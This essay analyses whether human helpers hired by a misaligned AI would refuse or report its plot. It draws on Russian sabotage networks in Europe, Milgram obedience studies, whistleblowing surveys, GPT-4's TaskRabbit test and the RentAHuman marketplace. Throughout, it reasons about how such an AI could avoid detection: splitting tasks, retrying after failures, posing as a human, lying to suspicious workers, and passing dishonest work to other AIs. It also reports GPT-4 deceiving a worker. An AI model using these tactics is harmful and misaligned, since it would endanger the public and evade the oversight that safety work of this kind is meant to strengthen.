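In other cases, physical evidence mattered more than talk. On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, and the authorities defused it. According to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026), investigators believed about four weeks later that they had identified two likely perpetrators. In Paris, surveillance cameras recorded a man putting up pro-Russian posters on the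 Arc de Triomphe, and police later arrested him and two others.

Many arrests come long after the act, though they may still deter future recruits and prevent later attacks. Latvian authorities have charged four people over a series of operations that included an arson attack in autumn 2023. They detained three of the four in spring 2025, about a year and a half after the fire, and found the fourth already in prison for an unrelated crime.

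Payment records could in principle reveal a network early. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which the London defence think tank published in January 2026, draws on a workshop of police, researchers and investigative journalists. Participants described payments ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder. In one case, analysts traced payments to three saboteurs back to a single source, which suggests that early detection is possible. But the authorities typically identify a handler's accounts only after making arrests, so the records have mostly helped to explain plots they had already discovered.

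The workshop's participants also said that handlers often fail to pay what they promised. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 was promised €10,000 but received only a used vehicle. A cheated recruit has a grievance against the handler, but going to the police would mean confessing to a serious crime. RUSI proposes rewards for people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious offers of money. The rewards would mainly reach people who haven't yet done anything wrong.

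In 2025 Poland's ABW made such reports easier by launching a Telegram chatbot, in four languages, through which people can report offers to commit sabotage. Its description of the tool does not give the number of reports received. The agency says that it relies primarily on help from citizens and that the law forbids it ever to reveal who they are. If police stopped a plot because a recruit had turned informer, the public account might therefore credit the officers' skill, or there might be no public account at all, so the scarcity of published tips from recruits is weak evidence that recruits seldom give them.

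Anyone who recruits openly can end up talking to an investigator. Several participants in RUSI's workshop had posed as would-be recruits on Telegram. The recruiters asked for a passport copy or a few personal details, didn't verify them, and offered a choice of tasks. A planner that needs hundreds of strangers can't vet them all carefully.

### Catching a helper and stopping the director

The operation continued after Murillo's arrest in July 2024. In September, two pairs of saboteurs tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplied Ukraine's armed forces. The second pair travelled from Spain and failed to burn the equipment. ICCT links the saboteurs to a wider network that included a Colombian who had plotted attacks in Romania. DW found that Romagoza had recruited at least a dozen people for attacks in four countries. Two years later the authorities were still looking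 for him, and he may still be in Russia, according to Teraz.sk's *Podpaľača z Kolumbie naverboval kubánsky učiteľ tanca v Rusku* (2026).

Other cases ended similarly. Serbian police arrested eleven people over provocations in France and Germany, but the man who had reportedly trained them remained at large. After an explosion on a Polish railway line in November 2025, the two main suspects fled to Belarus, and Interpol notices haven't brought them back. A British court convicted a Bulgarian spy ring whose director, Jan Marsalek, is a fugitive. But authorities sometimes charge people higher up. Notes from Poland reports that Polish prosecutors have charged a Russian man with coordinating at least 30 operatives for the Federal Security Service, one of Russia's intelligence agencies.

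Helpers can seldom identify the people at the top because they don't know them. Schuurman found that the networks are hierarchical and compartmentalised, with handlers and intermediaries between the intelligence officers and the people who carry out the work. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), Hans-Jakob Schindler likewise writes that handlers hire agents for a single purpose and that these agents understand little of how Russian intelligence is organised. But Schuurman's full article, *Russia's low-level agents*, finds that officers follow their own security rules inconsistently, which limits Moscow's ability to claim ignorance.

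Even when a government identifies the director, it may not be able to do much. Germany blamed Russia for the Leipzig attack and responded by closing the Russian consulate in Bonn and ending the contract for a Russian cultural centre in Berlin, according to Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). Poland has closed all three Russian consulates in the country. These measures may make the campaign less worthwhile for Russia, but they don't put any senior officers in prison.

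A leak in this campaign usually ends one job, whereas in the simple models of exposure it ends the whole plan. The handler can then hire someone else. When one recruit failed to burn down a house, for example, handlers advertised the job again in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

The ability to try again can matter more than the chance of getting caught. Suppose police foil 60 percent of jobs, independently of one another. A handler who sends five crews after the same target, one at a time, has a 92 percent chance that at least one will succeed. A planner who needs five different jobs to all succeed on the first attempt has only a 1 percent chance. But if the planner can attempt each job up to five times, the chance rises to 67 percent.

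An AI with a complicated plan would be in the second planner's weak position if its first failure led investigators to the rest of the scheme, and in the third planner's strong position if every failure looked like an isolated crime. European experience gives some reason to expect that failures would look isolated. According to RUSI, prosecutors often charge recruits only with the visible offence, such as arson or vandalism. In its example, someone who sets fire to a paint factory close to a refinery and a major river might be charged with minor arson, although the fire could have caused a much larger disaster.

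Investigators have become better at linking cases. After incendiary parcels ignited at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024, officials from nine countries cooperated on a Lithuanian case about a plot to send such parcels, and investigated 15 people. At the time, governments had good reason to suspect Russia.

Once identified, an AI would be easier to stop than the Russian state, because whoever controlled its computers could shut it down. One helper who kept the messages might therefore help more than a dozen arrested arsonists have in Europe. This advantage would disappear if the AI had a protected headquarters like the one in Karnofsky's scenario.

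### Why Russia is turning to professionals

In May 2026, ABW reported that Russian sabotage in Poland had become more professional. In 2023, the Russian services relied mainly on one-off agents hired online. Over the next two years, they put more effort into complex cells built on close-knit criminal groups, preferably with former soldiers or Wagner mercenaries, and expanded training inside Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* notes that some earlier recruits did not know they were working for Moscow.

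ABW doesn't say that Russia made this change because too many strangers refused, talked or went to the police. Such a reason would support the tripwire argument. The Financial Times reported that using amateurs reduced competence and security and caused more plots to fail, but most of the known mistakes show only incompetence. Earl acted too early, and the second crew in Lithuania couldn't start a fire. An incompetent helper may leave evidence for the police, but that is different from deciding to expose the plan, and better instructions or closer supervision could prevent some of the mistakes.

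More ambitious operations could also explain the change, since derailing a train takes more skill than spraying graffiti. Colonel Rafał Syrysko, the head of ABW, told a Polish newspaper that using criminals shortens training and makes the methods more brutal, according to TVP Info. He also said that Russia uses large numbers of cheap agents partly to overload Polish counterintelligence and distract it from more serious operations. If so, the planners expected and perhaps wanted many amateurs to be arrested, so the arrests give them little reason to stop hiring amateurs. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) similarly describes recent Russian intelligence work as favoring quantity over precision.

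Some of the new professionals may have started as amateurs. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that the label "disposable" distracts from unidentified recruits who are moving on to more complex tasks. On this view, the cheap early jobs are a trial period, and recruits who stay silent and do the work well get promoted. The helpers on a later, more important job would then have a lower p than the strangers who answered the first advertisement.

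The European dataset doesn't yet show a shift towards recruiting criminals. At least 35 of the first 131 perpetrators (27 percent) had a criminal past, as did 44 of the 172 in the update (26 percent). But most of the added incidents date from before the summer of 2025, and recent cases are slow to become public, so these totals could easily miss a change in Poland.

The recruits' unreliability probably contributed to the move, though the evidence doesn't show whether they were clumsy or disloyal. It suggests that a director with years of practice in hiring strangers found them inadequate for its hardest jobs. An AI with similarly difficult work might also need an organised group. The group would be more dependable, but its leaders would probably want to know what they were agreeing to, and they could betray or blackmail the AI.

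### Small acts that were meant to be noticed

Most of the jobs in the European campaign were short and fairly simple. Someone could photograph a railway or burn a vehicle in a day. Some of the attacks could still have killed many people, and ABW believes the Russian services accepted this risk, especially in plots that might have caused air or rail disasters. The campaign is therefore good evidence that strangers will do dangerous and plainly criminal work for an employer they have never met. Like the killing of Kim Jong-nam, it is much weaker evidence about plans that take months.

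The handlers also needed less secrecy than a planner who wants to avoid all attention until the end. RUSI's workshop participants stressed that even a failed attack can spread fear, use up police time and reveal how quickly the authorities respond. In Paris, two Moldovans admitted to painting dozens of Stars of David for a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread pictures of the stars online. In another case, the perpetrator wrote a social media post about the damage before causing it.

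A director who wants publicity and loses little when recruits go to prison has no reason to pay for careful ones. The number of arrests in Europe may therefore overstate the risk of getting caught for an AI that chose its helpers patiently and gave them jobs that looked legal. But such an AI would give up much of what made the Russian method cheap and fast, because the Russian handlers could accept almost anyone and didn't need any particular job to succeed.

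## Experiments and surveys on refusing, suspecting and reporting

The records of the Russian campaign leave out people who ignored or turned down an offer of work. Psychologists can count such people in experiments, because they choose whom to ask and see what everyone does. The harms in these experiments are far smaller than a catastrophe, so the percentages may not apply to catastrophic schemes, but comparing different versions of an experiment can show what makes people more likely to refuse.

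### Refusing an order

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts even though the learner screamed in the next room.

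Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Only 323 of the 740 participants, or 44 percent, obeyed.

| Version of the experiment | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner screams in the next room (baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Participant reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
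| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions and goes away | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes away | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

An AI that gives orders through a screen is more like an experimenter who left the room than one who stayed. In Haslam and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between versions of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two thirds. This favours the tripwire argument, since most of the people an AI could reach would be far from any authority it claimed to have.

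People may obey partly because they dread defying someone face to face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites supporting evidence from an analysis of different versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. In versions where participants could stop without confronting the experimenter, an average of about 11 percent gave all the shocks, compared with 55 percent where they could not. Someone with doubts about a job an AI gave them could stop answering its messages, but if they didn't report it, their refusal would only delay the plan.

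Seeing others refuse has an even stronger effect. When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants completed the shocks. An AI that hired people separately would keep them from seeing others refuse, so compartmentalisation could make refusal less likely as well as hiding the plan's purpose.

Dividing the work may also make people more willing to knowingly contribute to harm. When someone else gave the shocks and participants only read out the questions, 37 of 40 kept going although they could hear the learner scream. A planner might therefore benefit from splitting up a task even if every helper understood it.

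### Doubts about Milgram's results

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on archival research to argue that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, then made a film that played down resistance. This is a good reason not to treat the 62.5 percent obedience rate as a fact about human nature. It weakens the comparisons between versions of the experiment less, although most versions had only 20 or 40 participants.

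Another objection is that many participants saw through the deception. Gina Perry and her colleagues analysed 656 questionnaires participants filled in afterwards. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. If so, people who are sure they are doing serious harm refuse more often than the headline result suggests.

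But participants who had given every shock also had a motive to say later that they had never believed the shocks were real. Some philosophers think disbelief can't explain the results in general, because it fits poorly with what participants did and how they described the experience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* presents a method that avoids the problem by using real shocks and telling participants so.

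Disbelief could matter a good deal in an AI's plot, because a helper who takes an alarming instruction for a game or a test might carry it out. The women in Kuala Lumpur said they thought they were taking part in a prank, and some of Milgram's participants apparently continued because they didn't believe the shocks were real.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions suggest that obedience can also be careless. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of them. Each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step sequence, and no fully obedient participant followed the steps every time. On average, these participants broke the rules in 48 percent of the sequences, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. People who eventually refused to continue broke them in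 31 percent of the sequences they completed.

The recordings can't show whether stress, forgetfulness or something else caused the mistakes. If stress caused them, an AI that persuaded a frightened technician to continue might still get bad laboratory work. A bad enough mistake could stop a plan that nobody had reported.

For ethical reasons, psychologists can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure, so recent versions stop at 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay, but 36 of 40 still pressed all ten switches. Of another 40 who had first spent time teaching the learner, 31 pressed all ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

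These results show that high obedience isn't peculiar to America in the 1960s, but they are weak evidence about severe harm because the researchers used a lower voltage and removed the learner's final demand to be let out. Participants in other experiments have refused far more often. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing a task, and only 30 percent obeyed throughout.

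### From refusing to reporting

Milgram's participants could refuse, but he gave them no official to complain to. In 2012, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published an experiment in which participants could do both. The experimenter asked 149 people to write a message supporting a plainly unethical study of sensory deprivation. They could write it, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by putting a completed form in a mailbox.

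About 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the study. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do in this situation, only 4 percent expected to comply. Our intuition that somebody would surely say something is the same kind of prediction, and probably just as unreliable.

Even so, a 9 percent reporting rate would be high for a planner who needs many people. If an AI made a similarly objectionable request to seven people, and they decided independently, there would be an even chance that at least one would report it. In the 2012 experiment, about two in five of those who didn't simply comply reported the study. If objectors reported at that rate in the earlier example of a job that four out of five people turn down, the chance of a report before somebody took the job would be 62 percent instead of 7 percent.

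But reporting was unusually easy in this experiment. The participants had a form and a mailbox, they knew which committee was responsible, and they had done nothing illegal. A helper who suspected an online employer would have to find the right authority and explain the story from the beginning.

The researchers found no significant differences in personality between people who complied, people who refused and people who reported. A planner may therefore find it hard to screen out likely informers with a personality questionnaire. But only about 14 people reported the study, so the experiment could have detected only large differences.

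Employee surveys show much higher rates of reporting. Gallup found that 43 percent of employees with first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour in the past year had reported it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, puts the figure at half. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) found a rate of 72 percent in its 2023 survey, according to Jaeger.

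The surveys differ in whom they ask and probably in what they count as misconduct. ECI (2023) found that 65 percent of employees had seen some misconduct in the past year, which suggests that the term covers many fairly ordinary offences. All three figures are also self-reported, and some people may claim to have spoken up when they only grumbled to a colleague. The figures also include reports to a manager, which are a much smaller step than calling the police.

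Employees overestimate their own courage, as the people in the 2012 experiment did. The accounting firm EY cites an earlier Ethisphere report in which 93 percent said they would report misconduct if they saw it, but only 50 percent of those who had seen misconduct had reported it. In *What we say and what we do*, people could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks, and they kept more when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A poll asking people whether they would report an AI's plot would therefore be weak evidence of how many would.

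Gallup also asked employees why they had kept quiet. The main reasons included a belief that nobody would act (22 percent), fear of retaliation (20 percent) and a bad experience with an earlier report (9 percent). In a 2024 EY survey, more than half of respondents gave pressure not to report as a key reason.

Someone who works alone for an AI has no boss or colleagues nearby to apply pressure. Psychologists have found that people who value loyalty over fairness are less willing to report wrongdoing, and few people would feel much loyalty to an anonymous employer. These differences should make reporting more likely than in an ordinary workplace. But the fear that nobody would act could be stronger, because a report about a mysterious AI may sound ridiculous.

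The helper would probably also have less evidence to show. According to The Psychologist, research on whistleblowing suggests that organisations should teach employees what counts as sufficient evidence, discourage colleagues from dismissing their concerns and help them feel they have some leverage. A person who has seen one delivery for an unknown client has little evidence or leverage. A rewards scheme or a well-known reporting line might help with the lack of leverage but not the lack of evidence.

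EY found that 43 percent of board members had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19 percent of employees. Board members may simply hear about more misconduct, but the result still weakens the hope that an AI's more important allies, who would know more about its plan, would also be the most likely to expose it.

People who obey may still feel bad about what they did. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, researchers told participants to kill live insects in a coffee grinder. Those who obeyed thought they had killed the insects, and reported feeling highly responsible. A helper who felt this way might confess later, though guilt is also a reason to hide a crime.

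### Noticing that something is wrong

The people in these experiments and surveys already knew something was wrong. An unwitting helper would first have to notice it, and there is much less evidence about how often that happens. Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016) point out that researchers can hardly observe insiders who decide not to report. People who never became suspicious are even harder to find, because they wouldn't know they had anything to tell an interviewer.

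A direct test would be to hire people for ordinary-looking parts of a harmful project and count how many worked out its purpose. Psychologists seem to have run very few such tests. The nearest substitute is the number of participants who see through an experiment's cover story. In the 2012 experiment, the researchers excluded 11 of the original 160 participants (7 percent) because they were suspicious. *Aversive Learning and Trait Aggression Influence Retaliatory Behavior* describes experiments in which participants gave shocks to a supposed opponent. In one set of answers, 78 percent believed that the other person really felt the shocks, and in another, 56 percent did.

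Between 7 and 44 percent of participants doubted what the researchers told them, depending on the story and how the researchers asked. The technician in the earlier example had a 30 percent chance of becoming suspicious, which falls within this range mostly by coincidence. People in a psychology experiment know that psychologists sometimes deceive participants. They also tend to suspect that an apparent harm is fake, whereas a helper would have to suspect that an apparently harmless job is dangerous.

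A helper who discovers that the employer is an AI might become suspicious. The usual way to study whether people can tell is the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to identify the human. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators could no longer do this reliably. But when Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran the test without a time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the language model for the human.

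Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, so their result is probably a poor guide to how well people would detect an AI now. Their point about time is still relevant, because a helper who works for an AI for months has many more chances to notice something odd than an interrogator in a short test. But interrogators know that one of the two parties they are questioning is a machine and try hard to catch it, while a helper who just wants to finish a job and get paid has no particular reason to suspect one.

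A helper who recognises that the client is an AI might still not suspect anything, because companies now use AI agents for a lot of routine business.

### Orders from a machine

If people resisted orders from machines, an AI would have to hide what it was. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether they do, using 977 Americans and real money. Each participant watched 20 ten-cent coins disappear from a screen, one per second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, but nobody enforced it. Waiting took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20.

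When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 percent followed it, compared with 63.9 percent when they read that another person had chosen it. With samples of this size, a true difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely. Whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person, participants who felt closer to its source complied more readily if they thought that others complied or should comply.

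The experiment measured what people did, and participants gave up money to follow the rule. But the rule was harmless, and human researchers had put it on the screen, so participants may have been obeying the researchers as much as ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that people don't automatically reject a machine's instructions, but much weaker evidence that they would obey harmful ones.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested a harmful order in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeating the 150-volt procedure with a humanoid robot as the experimenter. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people pressed every switch for the robot, and 18 of another 20 did so for a professor. With such small groups, true obedience to the robot could have been almost 20 percentage points lower. The robot was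 also in a university laboratory and shared the university's authority, which an AI hiring strangers would not have.

Other results suggest that machines have somewhat less authority than people. SWPS University in Poland reports an experiment in which 63 percent of people obeyed a robot and 75 percent obeyed a human. In four other experiments with a total of 1,701 participants, employees were consistently less inclined to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, seemingly in part because they saw less of a mind in the AI. An AI might therefore get more obedience by posing as a person.

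People can also be more reluctant than machines to carry out a dishonest request. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), one group of participants wrote instructions telling a human or a machine how to report a die roll, and earned between one and six cents depending on the number reported. Machines were far more likely than humans to obey an instruction to cheat completely. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the humans were clearly not happy to comply.

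The human agents in this experiment received written instructions from a stranger, as an AI's helpers would, and made real choices. Very little money was at stake, so the experiment can't show how many would have refused a large payment. It suggests that a misaligned AI would prefer to give dishonest work to other AI systems whenever it could be done on a computer. The people the AI still needed would mostly do physical jobs, and would probably see more of the plan's equipment than of its paperwork.

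### Persuasion by AI

An AI that can't give people orders might still persuade them to act. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push one side. The others read cards that were also one-sided. All then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or staking a cash bonus on their choice.

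The model often changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but its effect on actions was less consistent. The study measured two kinds of action for each topic, six in total, and the experimental groups differed significantly on only two. People who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition and to stake their bonus on an investment. They were not clearly more willing to donate to a political cause, pay for a supplement or consult an adviser.

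The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy discussions, it used them in 30 percent of its messages, compared with 9 percent for a version that had only the secret goal, but it was no more persuasive. If that holds more generally, a safeguard that screens for manipulative language could miss much of an AI's influence.

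*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) examined trust, compliance and decisions among 120 people and found that appeals to authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect. This fits with Milgram's finding that explicit orders matter, since hardly anyone chose the highest voltage when the experimenter left the decision to them. An AI could invent a company or an official to give its instructions more authority, but a suspicious helper could then check whether that company or official exists.

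Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may well be more persuasive. But all the actions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments were legal and low-stakes, and participants had little reason to think about them for long. A person who agrees to sign a petition after a short chat hasn't shown that they would commit a crime or keep one secret for months.

### Reporting a mass killing

Laboratory experiments are good at showing whether a change in circumstances makes a behavior more or less common. They can't show how often people would go to the police about a planned mass killing, because no ethics committee would let researchers convince someone that they were part of one. The decisions in these experiments also take minutes, while a real helper could think overnight and talk to a spouse, which gives them time to find the courage to report the plan or to talk themselves out of reporting it.

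The chance that one technician would get the plan stopped depends heavily on the reporting rate. If 9 percent of suspicious technicians made a report, as in the 2012 experiment, instead of 20 percent, that chance would fall from 3 to about 1.4 percent. With the 72 percent from ECI's workplace survey, it would rise to almost 11 percent. An even chance of stopping the plan would require 49 technicians at the 9 percent rate and 7 at the 72 percent rate.

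There are good reasons to expect a higher reporting rate for mass killing than for padded expenses. The harm is far greater, the helper or the helper's family might be among the victims, and almost everyone thinks the police should be involved. Yet by a rough estimate, only about 2 percent of participants in terrorist plots reported them. An AI's unwitting helpers would have fewer reasons to stay silent than those plotters, and would be more like the shop clerk in the Fort Dix case.

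The clerk, though, had an alarming video as evidence. Most helpers would see something much more ambiguous, such as an unlabelled crate or a client who refuses to meet. They would be more likely to suspect tax evasion or drug dealing than a threat to civilisation, and would report their suspicions about as often as people report those crimes.

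## What happens when AI systems hire people

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker suspected that his client was a robot and asked if it was. GPT-4 gave a false answer, and he believed it.

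ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the whole exchange and shows how much people steered it. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire somebody to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions in the browser and described the results in text.

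GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. Logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at seeing the puzzle. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether his client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, and told him it had a vision impairment. Five minutes later, he sent the answer to a second puzzle.

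By then the puzzle had expired, probably because going through a person took so long, and the researcher ended the test. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* leaves out both the hint and the failure, though it reports that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The test is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It is better evidence of how workers respond, since this one didn't know the researcher was helping, but he was only one person and the job was not obviously harmful.

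The worker's suspicion was correct, but he raised it with the only party that had a reason to mislead him. The earlier calculation for the technician didn't allow for this. Suppose that half of the technicians who become suspicious ask the AI about it, and that its answer satisfies four out of five of them. The share who remain suspicious would fall from 30 to 18 percent, and the chance that one technician gets the plan stopped would fall from 3 to 1.8 percent.

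### The jobs on RentAHuman

GPT-4 needed a researcher's help to use a website designed for people, but RentAHuman lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them directly. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels meant for software. Of the 99, programs with an access key posted 52, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services.

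These 99 listings may not have come from AI systems acting on their own, since a person can write a script that posts jobs or approve each job that an agent drafts. Mehta and Deshkumar call the figure a lower bound because an agent operating a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor. It is a lower bound on automated posts, but AI systems may have decided to post far fewer than 99 jobs.

Some job listings show clear signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address on the poster's own computer, where probably only a program would read them. A human fraudster with a script could leave the same traces. But if only a program reads the replies, a worker who writes back with a concern is raising it only with that program, much as the man on TaskRabbit did with the AI that hired him.

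The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers couldn't tell from the label whether a person or an AI was hiring them. Some could have guessed from a display name such as "Claude", and most presumably knew what the site was for, so learning that the client was an AI would hardly have alarmed them.

Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, manipulation of social media, attempts to get around login security, and referral fraud. They set a low bar for suspicion. The listings they marked as relevant to security included an agent's request for someone to meet a person in Barcelona with a cold soft drink.

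The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. These figures cover all the listings, not just the abusive ones, and most of the jobs were small, so they don't show what it would cost to hire someone for months of laboratory work or to keep that person quiet. About 92 percent of the listings let people work from anywhere, so few required someone to be at a particular address, which is the kind of help an AI without a body would most need.

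### Applying for a job and doing it

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings | 303 |
| Places for workers | 12,049 |
| Views | 568,948 |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places filled | 295 |

Far more people wanted work than got it. The typical listing attracted 29 applications, and questionable jobs also drew many. One listing for account fraud had 87, and the only listing in the login-security category had 79.

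However, applying takes very little effort, and many applicants may not have thought about what the job was for. Workers filled only 295 places, about 2 percent of those available, and 194 of these were in nine listings, mostly social media campaigns. The study's breakdown of applications by channel adds up to 29,953, not the 50,953 it reports, but even the lower number means about a hundred applications for every filled place. Nearly all applicants never had to decide whether to do the work, so these data can't show how many would have carried out a harmful job.

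Some people probably did work that the site never recorded as a hire. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and was never accepted or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients often get free work this way. One trial is weak evidence for that, and clients may also have closed listings they had lost interest in.

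Refusal protects less when there are many applicants. If 95 percent of people would turn down a job once they understood it, a client with 29 applicants would still have a 77 percent chance of finding somebody who would accept. But the client might have to explain the job to many people first. If one in fifty of those who refused told the police, as in the earlier example, a client who kept asking until somebody accepted would have about a 28 percent chance of being reported first. If only 80 percent of people refused, the chance would be 7 percent. So the more repugnant a job looks, the riskier it is to advertise, even where plenty of people want work. An AI would avoid this risk if it could make the job look harmless.

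### What workers have reported

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on the site. He offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply.

An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. Rogers dropped the job after learning that its undisclosed purpose was marketing, according to Futurism. The agent sent him ten messages within 24 hours and emailed him at work. A third job did not work out either.

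Rogers discovered a hidden purpose, withdrew and told the public, which is what a human tripwire should do. But he was a journalist looking for a story. An ordinary worker who found out that a delivery was a publicity stunt would probably make it anyway or forget about it. The agent's persistence might matter more in a serious case, because it annoyed Rogers and left him with written evidence.

There are few reports of agents getting useful physical work done. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. By March, Futurism had found that the typical job on the site was holding up a sign in public, and compared the site to a platform for marketing stunts. Semafor also reported more than 11,000 job advertisements in February, but this figure probably counts places for workers rather than separate advertisements.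 When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page showed 12,049 "bounties", exactly the number of places in their 303 listings.

Workers' other complaints are mostly about money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that some users have called the site a scam because it relies on cryptocurrency and lacks transparency. No marketplace appears to have published how many workers refused an AI agent's job because it seemed harmful, or reported one to the site or the police.

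Unlike researchers who study terrorist plots, a marketplace has a record of everyone who applied for a job, and it may have their messages too. It could count how many workers questioned a job, how many withdrew and how many complained. If moderators later found that some of the jobs were part of a fraud, these counts would give a direct estimate of p for unwitting helpers, at least for fraud.

### The marketplace as a second tripwire

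A worker on one of these sites usually sees one job, but the company that runs the site can see every job an account posts, along with the payments and timing. If an AI divides a plan so finely that no worker could recognise it, a company that handles all the pieces still might. This makes the company a second tripwire, which the AI can't weaken just by telling each worker less.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse they found. They wrote seven rules that look for certain keywords or for unusual combinations of price and number of workers. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive. The site did not seem to be doing any such screening at the time, and openly fraudulent listings stayed up.

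The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 listings and already knew what the rules had to catch. Their totals also don't match. The six categories of abuse contain only 35 listings, but they counted 51 as abusive in the screening test. Most of the success came from a rule that flags low-paid jobs with many places, which caught 35 listings by itself. Bulk buying of this kind is typical of social media fraud, but a client hiring one well-paid technician wouldn't fit that pattern.

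Each of the seven rules also judges one listing at a time, so the test leaves out the marketplace's main advantage over a worker, which is that it can compare jobs. Comparing them would sometimes be easy. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles and could link jobs posted under different names to a single account. Noticing that several different and individually harmless jobs served one dangerous purpose would be much harder, and nobody seems to have tested whether a marketplace could do it.

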